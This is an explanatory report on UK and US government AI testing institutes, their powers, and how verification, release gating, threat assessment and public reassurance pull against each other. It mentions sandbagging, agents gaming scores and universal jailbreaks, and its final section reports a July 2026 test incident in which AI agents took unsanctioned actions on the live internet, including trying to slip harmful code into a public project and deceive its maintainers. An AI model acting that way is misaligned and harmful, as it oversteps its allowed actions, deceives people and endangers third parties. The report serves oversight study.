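# Conflicts between verification, gating, threat assessment and public reassurance within one government AI testing institute

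## What government AI testing institutes are and what powers they have

Government AI testing institutes are technical bodies that measure what the most advanced AI models can do and how well their safeguards work. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST publishes the office's mandate on a page titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

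CAISI has a broad mandate for one office. It is industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified tests for capabilities that may endanger national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses US adversaries' AI systems, including for backdoors (hidden routes by which an outsider could exploit a system), and tracks the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. Abroad, it represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and works with NIST staff towards American dominance of international standards. Its other tasks are more typical of a standards agency. It writes guidelines on measuring and improving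 security, helps companies develop voluntary standards, and works on test methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

The "super intelligence" in the name is simply the Trump administration's current term for AI. It does not refer to machines that surpass people.

### From a model's arrival to the report

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, states that an evaluation "does not constitute a pass/fail test". An evaluation produces a measurement, and someone must then decide how to respond to it.

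A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the most it can do through tools, better prompts, more computing time and reduced safeguards. A model that fails a programming task with one attempt and no tools may well succeed with twenty attempts and a way to run its own code. A low score may therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not try hard enough. In 2023, the UK government included the problem of evaluators underestimating a system in the new institute's list of possible research projects.

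Testers also need access to the model itself. When a developer grants this before release, it is called pre-deployment access. Testers do not need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model, because the developer has published the trained parameters and anyone can run them. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, so the US centre could assess it without asking the company for access.

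A developer might offer an institute a new model some weeks before release, and the institute might want to know how much the model could help someone make a chemical weapon. Typically the developer keeps the model's parameters on its own computers and lets the testers query the model remotely. The testers may ask for one version with the safeguards meant for the public, to see what an ordinary user would get, and another with the safeguards turned down, to see what a user could get if they failed.

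Next they need questions that were not in the model's training data, since otherwise a high score may reflect memorization. One set made for this purpose is DualChem, which the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISSI and released in October 2026. It covers dual-use chemistry, meaning procedures useful to both legitimate laboratories and weapon-makers. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts curated the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale keeps them private.

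The testers run the questions, with as much elicitation as time allows, and grade the answers. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on DualChem. The models generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Part of any difference in scores is due to luck in which questions were included. If one treats the 600 questions as a random sample, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1−p)/600), or about two percentage points when p is 0.5, which gives a margin of roughly four points either way. The best model's 17-point lead is far outside that margin, but a two-point difference between two models would be much harder to interpret.

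Accuracy doesn't show whether a model will answer, because a capable model may still decline. In the DualChem tests, models often recognised a question as potentially dual-use but answered it anyway in most cases. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they did not find that pattern. In a fuller test the institute would also attack the safeguards directly. Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's director, reports in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that biosecurity testing with the developers OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", which are techniques that get round a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests.

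Before anyone relies on the scores, testers have to check whether they reflect what the model can do. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, can find shortcuts that raise their scores without completing the task as intended, and CAISI's research blog has a post on this kind of cheating. UK AISI has experimented with ways to detect the opposite problem, sandbagging, in which a model underperforms during testing and so appears less capable than it is.

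The government wants to know a model's uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could already do. Even a sound DualChem score is only indirect evidence of uplift, because the test grades the model's answers and no novice tries to make anything with them. A direct measurement would compare people who have the model with people who do not. Methods for evaluating uplift are far from settled, and NIST has a draft guide open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

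The last step is to report the findings. The developer normally sees them and can repair weak safeguards before release. Officials also receive them, and some version may reach the public. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government itself has to do the analysis and make the policy decisions after a test of this kind.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the prime minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023. That November the government made the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It did so through a policy paper presented to Parliament, without passing a law. The institute's stated mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to do this by testing systems, doing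 basic safety research and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public.

In one paragraph of the paper, the UK government gave two reasons for having a state body: public accountability and secrecy. It argued that developers tested their own systems to no common standard and nobody outside could verify the results, so governments had a key role in "providing publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems". It also said that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because the work requires access to very sensitive knowledge. A team testing whether a model could help design a pathogen needs to know which details a weapon-maker would find useful, and states guard that knowledge closely.

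According to the paper, the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation", although ministers expected its research to inform regulation and to supply technical tools for it. It "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions", and its evaluations do not aim to designate any system as safe. Access to models and action on the institute's findings both depended on companies' agreement. The paper gave the institute no right to demand models. The leading companies had pledged priority access to the Taskforce, and the government wrote that it would seek the same for the institute. It also hoped to develop processes by which companies would act on the institute's findings.

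The institute had generous resources for a body of this kind. The government put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce and claimed that no other country was spending as much on AI safety. This was not a yearly budget, though it is sometimes taken for one. Ministers promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. They also gave it priority use of publicly funded computing, including the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. The Taskforce's researchers became the first staff, and the government planned to add secondees from companies and civil society. Neither the founding paper nor Beaumont's review includes a headcount, but the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, which gives some idea of its scale.

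In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. Beaumont describes the new name as reflecting "a clearer, more focused remit". In 2023 the remit had been wide, with four testing priorities: capabilities that criminals or weapon-makers could misuse, effects on society such as bias and harm to democracy, the strength of safeguards, and the possibility that people lose control of a system. The institute's first public report on trends, in December 2025, concentrated on cyber, biology, chemistry, software engineering and safeguards. The remit seems to have narrowed less than the new name suggests, because in 2025 the institute also published a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants and agreed to work with Google DeepMind on, among other things, AI's effects on economic activity.

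### The US centre and its three names

The American body has changed more. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, part of the Department of Commerce. In March 2024, its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described a vision centered on reducing the risks of models and marking AI-generated content so that people could recognize it. The institute also worked with allied governments, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to collaborate with it on safety tests.

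In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* quotes his stated reason, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The centre stayed in NIST and continued testing, but Lutnick changed its wider purpose. It was given the job of opposing foreign regulation, and the non-profit SSTI reported at the time that the Commerce Department now described it as industry's primary point of contact within the government.

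The third name, which came in the autumn of 2026, seems to have a much simpler explanation. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order does not change the technology's legal definition, and that the White House objected to the old term because it implied that the tools merely copy human thinking. Trump has since said, "It's not artificial, it's super", as quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

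NIST last edited its general AI page, which dates from 2017, the day after the order was signed, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence*. By 28 October FedScoop was describing CAISSI as "recently renamed". The centre was therefore very probably renamed within four weeks of the order and as a result of it, though NIST gives neither a date nor a reason on the centre's own page. The main parts of the mandate survived. The contact role, the voluntary agreements, the focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the brief against foreign regulation all date from Lutnick's change in June 2025, which therefore matters much more than the latest one for understanding what the office is for.

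CAISSI's legal position resembles that of its British counterpart. Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on AI innovation and security, in June, but the mandate on the centre's page still provides for voluntary agreements and includes no power to demand a model or delay a release. The mandate also limits CAISSI to leading "unclassified" tests, which it can run without secret material. It coordinates with the defence and intelligence agencies on the rest of the government's work.

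Of the two, the centre appears to have far fewer resources. NIST lists no staff numbers or budget on the centre's page. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called it a "tiny" division in November 2026 and said it had no permanent leader. According to the same article, the centre's staff were by then reporting to the White House, although it is formally an office of a standards agency.

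Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national bodies that work together on methods for testing advanced AI. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and first met in San Francisco.

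## The four jobs: verification, gating, threat assessment and reassurance

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025, explained what its tests were for. Independent testers can check companies' claims about their models, which supports public confidence. They can tell developers where safeguards are weak, and they keep the government aware of emerging risks. Testers who work for the state can also use secret knowledge to judge threats to national security. UK AISI presented all of these as benefits of one activity.

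Each benefit goes to a different audience, though, and people with plans for AI now want to rely on the results for decisions with much higher stakes. Four jobs cover most of what they ask for: verification, gating, threat assessment and reassurance. The jobs differ in the question the institute answers, who relies on the answer, what the institute needs, how it can fail and who must be able to check its work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows an account of such checking from the scholar Mark Bovens, in which someone must be able to observe what a body does, make it justify itself before a competent forum, and impose consequences if the justification fails.

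### Verification

Verification means checking a claim or commitment in a way that convinces a party with reason to distrust whoever made it. A customer who already trusts the developer doesn't need verification, because the developer's own test report is enough. An institute can measure everything correctly and still fail at verification if the sceptic has good reason to think the developer chose the questions.

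When a company claims that its new model refuses to help anyone make a nerve agent, the institute has to find out whether this is true of the model the company will sell. Customers, ministers and rival companies may rely on the answer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a licensed body of experts should do this. The body should work within a stated scope that specifies the model version, its permitted uses, the tools connected to it and anything the reviewers left out. It should issue its findings "whether favorable or unfavorable" and record the basis for each. It has to review the model again when the developer updates it.

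To verify a developer's claim, the institute needs the exact version of the AI system that the claim covers, the developer's supporting evidence, and freedom to publish an unfavourable finding. People who doubt the claim, or experts they trust, must be able to examine the institute's methods. The institute fails most obviously when it endorses a false claim, but it also fails when it rejects a true one.

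Kalkar and colleagues observe that independent evaluation currently relies on the "goodwill of a small group of high-value frontier companies". Two federal proposals from 2026 would change this. A discussion draft released in June would make CAISI the main body licensing private verifiers, which would assess frontier models for catastrophic risk, so the US centre would mostly judge other testers. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by outside verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department.

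"Verification" can also mean checking that a state is complying with an agreement. This is a very different task, because the party that has to be convinced is a rival government. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that countries want justified confidence in one another's compliance because they do not trust each other "to self-enforce an agreement".

The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems. Because the parties would not trust one another, the draft makes verification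 "a key part of the agreement". Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign soon, and in the July 2026 version they still write that the political will does not exist.

The inspectors in this plan would spend much of their time on computer chips. The draft measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need monitoring, and the parties would ban runs above 10²⁴. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. If each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, 16 chips would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would pass the monitoring threshold in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach the banned level. A state that wanted to cheat quickly would therefore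 need a much larger cluster, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding.

Scher and colleagues propose checking how owners use the chips by stationing resident inspectors, installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning declared computing jobs to see whether the results match. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which collects data from more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. If the available methods don't give inspectors enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

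UK AISI and CAISSI practise few of these skills when they test a model. The draft provides for model tests, but officials of the coalition's own technical body would run them. Member governments might learn which tests took place and receive a summary, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the details as "secret by default". The rival state has to be able to check the work, partly through the technical body and partly through its own intelligence services. If inspectors miss a secret project, everyone else is left exposed to it, while a false accusation could lead to sanctions or, in the extreme, an attack.

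Under the plan, each signatory would also create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the restrictions on research, and a testing institute would be a candidate for that role. Before any agreement, Scher and colleagues recommend a US government team to assess "existing and planned domestic and international AI models". That work is much closer to what CAISI does now.

Interest in international verification extends beyond people who want a halt. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI company researchers had appealed for US support of an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Each side of an agreement to slow down would want evidence that the other was keeping to it, much as with an agreement to stop.

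### Gating

Gating makes a model's release depend on a test result or an official decision. That result or decision determines whether the developer may release the model now, and on what conditions. The developer uses it to plan its business, and the public relies on it for protection.

The best-known plan for gating from scientists is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), by the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty co-authors. They argue that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable future systems. Governments should also be ready to halt development and deployment "in response to worrying capabilities". Some of the requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones, so governments would not have to agree beforehand on how fast it would advance. *Science* published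 the final version in May 2024.

The plan requires developers to let outside auditors work on site, inspect a model's internals and train it further, from the start of its development. Even so, Bengio and colleagues don't expect testing to prove that a model is safe. Tests sometimes reveal dangerous abilities, they write, but "cannot reliably rule them out", because the same model may do better in a slightly different setting. They also say it is "unclear if governments can quickly build the immense expertise needed" for reliable tests. They would therefore put the burden of proof on developers. A developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its plans keep the risks acceptably low, and officials would examine the argument and run their own tests.

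Hinton and Bengio kept pressing governments in 2026. In September they joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in a paper on AI systems that automate AI research. Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026) reports that the group wants governments to prepare now. In October they were among about 400 scientists who called for an international body to oversee containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the signatories want these models isolated from outside networks at first and placed under independent oversight. Such standards would control where a developer may run a model during testing, whereas a licence to release covers what happens afterwards.

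In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes "release gate regulation", in which regulators decide whether to authorise a high-risk model based on tests by independent bodies such as the institutes. The tester and the decision-maker could be separate. A regulator with doubts could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training instead of approving or refusing the model outright.

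ControlAI, the campaign group behind *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent human extinction from AI, would go further and turn the institutes into "independent national AI regulators" with enforcement powers. Its British proposal would have UK AISI license developers, and ControlAI says the government has already promised to move the institute from an advisory to a statutory footing. Its American brief would combine gating and threat assessment in one regulator, which would both license developers and assess threats and trends. ControlAI suggests that fees from the regulated companies could fund this regulator.

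A gating institute needs access to every model the rules cover, including those of unwilling developers, and someone needs legal power to stop a release. The American centre's mandate includes no such power, and adding it would be difficult under present law. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models "would almost certainly require new legislation", although existing laws might achieve some of its goals. Courts and legislators must be able to check a gatekeeper, and developers must be able to contest its decisions. A gatekeeper fails if it lets a dangerous model through or keeps a useful and reasonably safe one from the public.

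Countries can build the capacity to measure AI systems without gating their release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, an index of national capacities, scores pre-deployment assessment separately from requirements for approval, licensing or filing. Some people want only the measurement. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that governments should mostly strengthen the defences around it instead of restricting who may build it. They still want governments to fund research on risks and monitor failures, because better evidence would help settle policy disagreements. OpenAI, in its blueprint for a federal framework, asks for institutions capable of "evaluating frontier systems, identifying emerging risks, and informing decisions" about governance.

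UK AISI had a more technical reason for caution. It judged the science "too nascent" for independent tests to certify a system as safe. That is a serious objection to any gate that opens automatically after a good test result. It is a weaker objection to the proposal by Bengio and colleagues, under which a developer that cannot show its system is safe does not get permission.

### Threat assessment

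Threat assessment means telling the institute's own government how models, including foreign ones, could harm national security. An analyst has to judge who might use a model, against what target, and how soon. Ministers, intelligence agencies and the people who defend hospitals or power grids rely on these judgments.

To assess threats, the institute needs to find the most a determined attacker could get out of a model and connect it to a realistic route to harm. UK AISI notes that such detailed work often requires highly sensitive information about "specific paths to harm and about threat actors". A model's score on a set of hacking exercises is much more useful to an analyst who knows which hostile groups are short of hackers. The institute also needs companies to tell it, in confidence, what they know. Officials and legislators with security clearance can check the resulting report, but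 the public generally can't.

The obvious way for threat assessment to fail is to miss what a rival's models can do, leaving the government surprised. It can also exaggerate their abilities, an error that may be harder to detect because so few people see the evidence. The government may then hurry its own developers or restrict trade for no good reason.

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, gives this job to the US centre, CAISI. CAISI is to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and to assess adversaries' systems and compare their capabilities with those of American ones.

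MIRI's researchers oppose the race, but they also want threat assessment. Scher and colleagues list steps the US could take at once, including private information-sharing between AI companies and officials, and an agency to assess what advanced AI means for weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and the automation of AI research. A government would need many of the same measurements to judge how far ahead it is in the race or how much time it has left to arrange a halt.

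### Reassurance

Reassurance means giving the public good reason to be confident, which requires that the institute would also have reported bad news. Most people cannot run a test or judge one, and they usually have no particular claim in mind. They want to know whether the models around them are safe enough. Verification differs because the sceptic has a specific claim to check and may well have its own experts.

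The condition about bad news follows from how evidence works. Let d be the chance that a model is dangerous, before anyone hears from the institute. Let s be the chance that the institute would give a dangerous model a clean report, because it either missed the danger or kept quiet about it. Suppose also that safe models always get a clean report. After a clean report, the chance that the model is dangerous is

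ds / (ds + 1 − d).

If d is 20% and s is 10%, a clean report lowers the chance of danger to about 2%. If s is 50%, it lowers it only to 11%. If the institute never publishes bad news, s is 100% and the chance remains 20%, so the public learns nothing from the report, however good the testing was.

This also separates reassurance from promotion. A promoter wants people to feel confident whatever the facts are. A tourist board may say only true things about a beach, but nobody expects it to announce that the water is polluted. Before relying on an institute's good news, a citizen can reasonably ask when it last published something that embarrassed a domestic company or a minister. If it never has, the models may all have been fine, but outsiders cannot know whether they were.

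To reassure the public, the institute needs enough access to find problems and a right to publish that neither developers nor ministers can veto. Journalists, academics and legislators have to check its work on the public's behalf. The institute fails at this job if it gives false comfort, causes needless alarm, or reports good news that is correct but that nobody has grounds to believe.

Britain comes closest to giving its institute the job of reassuring the public. Public accountability was one of the government's reasons for founding UK AISI, and the institute later listed public confidence among the benefits of independent testing. Neither the government nor the institute offered a verdict on whether a model is safe, so the public was to get evidence without an official conclusion. NIST's list of tasks for CAISI includes nothing about telling the public whether models are safe. The centre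 does have a duty to promote American standards abroad, but that is different from reassuring the public.

None of the plans for a halt, a licence or a race has reassurance as its main purpose, although some include parts of it. The scientists who signed the October letter want a registry of serious security incidents and, Reuters reports, want it to become public eventually. Under MIRI's far more restrictive draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could release detailed test results to the public only if they judged that this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

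There is some evidence that Americans would welcome a body independent of the companies. Kalkar and colleagues report that 56% of respondents to a survey by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verifiers, would entrust the design of AI guardrails to "independent subject matter experts". But the question was about who should write the rules, so the survey doesn't show that people would believe a government laboratory's test results.

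### What each job needs

The table lists the jobs in rows and five needs in columns, with a separate row for each of the two kinds of verification. Each bold cell conflicts with at least one other bold cell in its column.

| Job | Access | Legal power | Secrecy | Publication | Foreign participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying a developer's claim | The exact version the claim covers, with the developer's evidence | None, if the developer consents | Trade secrets and dangerous details | **Every finding, good or bad** | Optional |
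| Verifying a state's compliance | Chips, data centres and training records | An international agreement, with domestic law behind it | Commercial and military secrets | Summaries for the parties | **The rival state must take part** |
| Gating | Every covered model, before release | **Power to demand a model and stop its release** | Trade secrets and dangerous details | Rules, decisions and reasons | Optional |
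| Threat assessment | Domestic and foreign models, with safeguards turned down | **None over release, so that companies speak freely** | **Findings, methods and sources** | **Little or nothing** | **Trusted allies at most** |
| Reassurance | Enough to find bad news | A right to publish without a veto | **As little as possible** | **All serious findings** | Optional, but may add credibility |

The access column has no bold cells because the jobs' access needs are mostly compatible. An institute with enough time and money could test one version of a model with its public safeguards and another without them.

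The conflict over secrecy and publication is much harder to avoid. An analyst may want to conceal the fact that a model has some ability, but if the public never hears of such findings, it has no reason to trust reassuring ones. An institute can reduce the conflict by publishing a summary and withholding the method, but only when the summary is safe to publish.

The conflict in the legal power column comes from developers' incentives. Companies that volunteer worrying results to a friendly office may volunteer fewer once that office can block a product. A law that compels disclosure could make up for some of this loss, but officials cannot easily demand a document they do not know exists.

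The most direct conflict is over foreign participation. An agreement between the United States and China requires Chinese officials to see enough to be convinced that the United States is complying, while American threat assessment is partly meant to keep information from them. Separate teams within one institute might manage both jobs, but each government would have to believe that the teams were kept separate.

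### A model that can break into hospitals

A hypothetical case illustrates these needs. A domestic developer gives an institute early access to a model it plans to release in three weeks. The testers build a copy of a hospital's network and turn down the model's safeguards. Starting from a receptionist's stolen password, the model reaches the server that controls the drug pumps in seven of twenty attempts. The developer has already told customers that the model they will get offers intruders no more help than a search engine. The director receives the result in the evening and has to decide what to do the next morning.

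If the job is to verify the developer's claim, the director asks for the exact version going on sale and orders the test again with the public safeguards on. The claim is about what customers will get, so the first result does not refute it. The institute publishes the second result whatever it is, and notes that it applies to one version of the model and one kind of network.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, an inspector would check whether the developer had declared the training run and kept it within the approved size. A model's ability to break into a hospital would not in itself violate the limits on training, but the technical body might use the test result to argue for a lower threshold. It could also send a summary to the member governments, including China's.

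If its job is gating, the institute tells the developer that the release cannot go ahead for now. It gives written reasons, because the developer may appeal, and says what would change the decision, such as safeguards that withstand a second round of attacks. UK AISI and CAISI could only ask for a delay. A developer on good terms with its testers might well agree, but would find that harder if a competitor launched in the same week.

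A director responsible for threat assessment classifies the result and briefs the security services and the officials who protect hospitals. The testers then run the same exercise on the best foreign and open-weight models, because the results could change the advice considerably. If a model that anyone can download succeeds in five of twenty attempts, delaying the domestic model will give hospitals very little extra time, and repairing their networks becomes the urgent task. The director says nothing in public, since criminals would learn from an announcement what to try.

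For reassurance, the institute prepares a public statement. It can omit the method and delay the statement a few days while hospitals close the worst gaps, but it can't leave out the finding. Patients have an interest in knowing, and people will judge the institute's next clean report by how it handled this finding.

Some of these actions fit together easily. One director could warn the hospitals, call the developer and order the second test in the same morning. But if a journalist then asks whether the new model is safe, the job of reassurance requires the institute to answer, while threat assessment requires it to decline. If the institute has answered that question about every earlier model, declining now will reveal the secret.

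## Why one test result does not serve all four jobs

In the hospital example, the model reached the drug pumps in seven of twenty attempts with its safeguards turned down. That result helps someone assess what a determined attacker could do. A patient, a licensing official and a rival government would each need a different number, and each number would require a different test. The four jobs therefore conflict over how to design the test, before anyone decides what to publish.

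### What each user needs the test to measure

A threat analyst wants a model tested with its safeguards off and as much elicitation as possible, but even those tests establish only a minimum for what the model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that when a system completes a task, "we know for certain the AI system can do at least this much". A failure is much less conclusive, because better tools can change the result. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds (software built around a model so that it can use tools and split up a task) raised average success on a programming benchmark by almost 40%. The institute accepts that its results may generally underestimate what models can do.

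A test of the released version under ordinary conditions, with its safeguards on, is more useful to the public. Those conditions include who is using the model. UK AISI found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with a group using only the internet. Testers cannot estimate everyday performance simply by discounting a maximum-capability score, because it is unclear how far an ability that appears in one setting carries over to another.

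A gatekeeper needs a fixed rule that developers know in advance. Many AI companies have already written such rules for themselves. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, describes the core of such a policy as a list of the specific abilities that the developer would be unprepared to handle safely. Testers then need proxy tasks, which stand in for the harm. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators can rely on these tasks only if evaluators state the assumptions behind them. In the hospital case, two of these assumptions are that the copied network resembles a real hospital's and that hospitals are where this model would do its damage.

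Fixed rules go out of date quickly. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) reported UK AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, a model released a year after officials set the rule would handle tasks about five times as long (2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3). The newest models were ahead of the trend.

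Tests also become less useful once models beat them. UK AISI measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest range the institute had built. A threat analyst now needs a harder one as soon as possible. But a gatekeeper who adopted it immediately would change the rule for developers who had already prepared a release, and could no longer compare new scores with old ones. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the US government's framework for testing hacking abilities, which is voluntary. Developers can probably accept a changing test more easily when they don't have to take it.

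For verification, a distrustful party must be able to repeat the test with the same model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts and marking scheme. Even then, the two results will seldom match exactly. If the hospital model's true success rate is 35%, twenty attempts will almost always produce between three and eleven successes, so a rival who repeats the test and gets four has not shown that anyone lied. The parties would have to agree beforehand on how many attempts to make and how large a difference counts as a contradiction.

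Repeatability also conflicts with the other jobs. A developer that knows the exact tasks can train its model on them, which makes the results unreliable for threat assessment. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat those tests.

### Where to set the threshold

Even if all four users accepted the same test, they would still disagree about how bad a score has to be before the institute issues a warning.

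Take a simple case in which 10% of new models are dangerous. A sensitive threshold flags a model on fairly weak evidence. It catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. A strict threshold demands stronger evidence, so it catches only 60% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags just 2% of the safe ones. Count the cost of one false alarm as 1 and the cost of one missed dangerous model as r. The expected cost per model tested is then

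sensitive: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.10 × r = 0.18 + 0.01r

strict: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 × r = 0.018 + 0.04r

Errors under the strict and sensitive thresholds do equal harm overall when a miss is 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm (0.162 = 0.03r, where r is that ratio). The strict threshold is therefore better if a miss is three times as bad, and the sensitive one is much better if a miss is twenty times as bad.

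| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed, per 1,000 tested | 10 | 40 |
| Safe models wrongly flagged, per 1,000 tested | 180 | 18 |
| Expected cost if a miss costs 3 false alarms | 0.21 | 0.138 |
| Expected cost if a miss costs 20 false alarms | 0.38 | 0.818 |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 33% | 77% |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 1.4% | 4.3% |

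An analyst who warns hospitals will usually treat a miss as well over 5.4 times as bad as a false alarm, because a false alarm takes up a few days of some officials' time, while a miss could lead to deaths. For a gatekeeper, the ratio could be much lower, because a false alarm keeps a useful product off the market and may lead to a court case. But that depends on what the gatekeeper fears. Someone who shares Bengio and Hinton's worries about catastrophe would consider a miss far worse than twenty false alarms.

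False accusations are a particular concern when verifying an international agreement. Under the sensitive threshold, two out of three flags would be wrong, which makes them a poor basis for sanctions. Inspectors might reasonably use the sensitive threshold to decide where to look more closely and the strict one to decide whom to accuse.

The sensitive threshold gives the public more reason to trust a clean result, because only 1.4% of the models it clears are dangerous. But the institute would also raise two false alarms for every real one, and people might well stop listening to its warnings.

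The break-even ratio is 0.6(1 − d)/d, where d is the share of models that are dangerous. The ratio is about 59 when 1% of models are dangerous and 1.4 when 30% are. Two officials who agree on how bad each kind of error is could therefore still choose different thresholds because they disagree about what share of new models is dangerous.

An institute can avoid some of this by publishing scores and leaving each user to apply a threshold. UK AISI already declines to issue pass or fail verdicts. However, nobody knows the real error rates. To measure them, testers would need a large set of models already known to be dangerous or safe, and no such set exists. The 90% and 20% above are assumptions, and a real gatekeeper would also have to guess these rates.

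### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a test to find the most that models could do, and the test had effects outside the institute. The testers ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an older one. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the conditions as deliberately permissive. The agents had access to the open internet, as a human attacker would, and the testers had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

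The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people and organisations on the live internet, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A human reviewer refused the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, though it wrote that in several cases the margin "between failure and success was narrow".

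The testers had deliberately given the agents an internet connection, so the agents did not break out of their isolated machines. The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within about an hour of the alert it stopped the runs and isolated the machines.

UK AISI attributes the behaviour to several causes. The agents kept searching for a way to finish a very hard task. Some of the testers' prompts contained mistakes that made the task look impossible within the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with these faulty instructions. The mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions. The law firm Pinsent Masons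 notes from the technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. The institute had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

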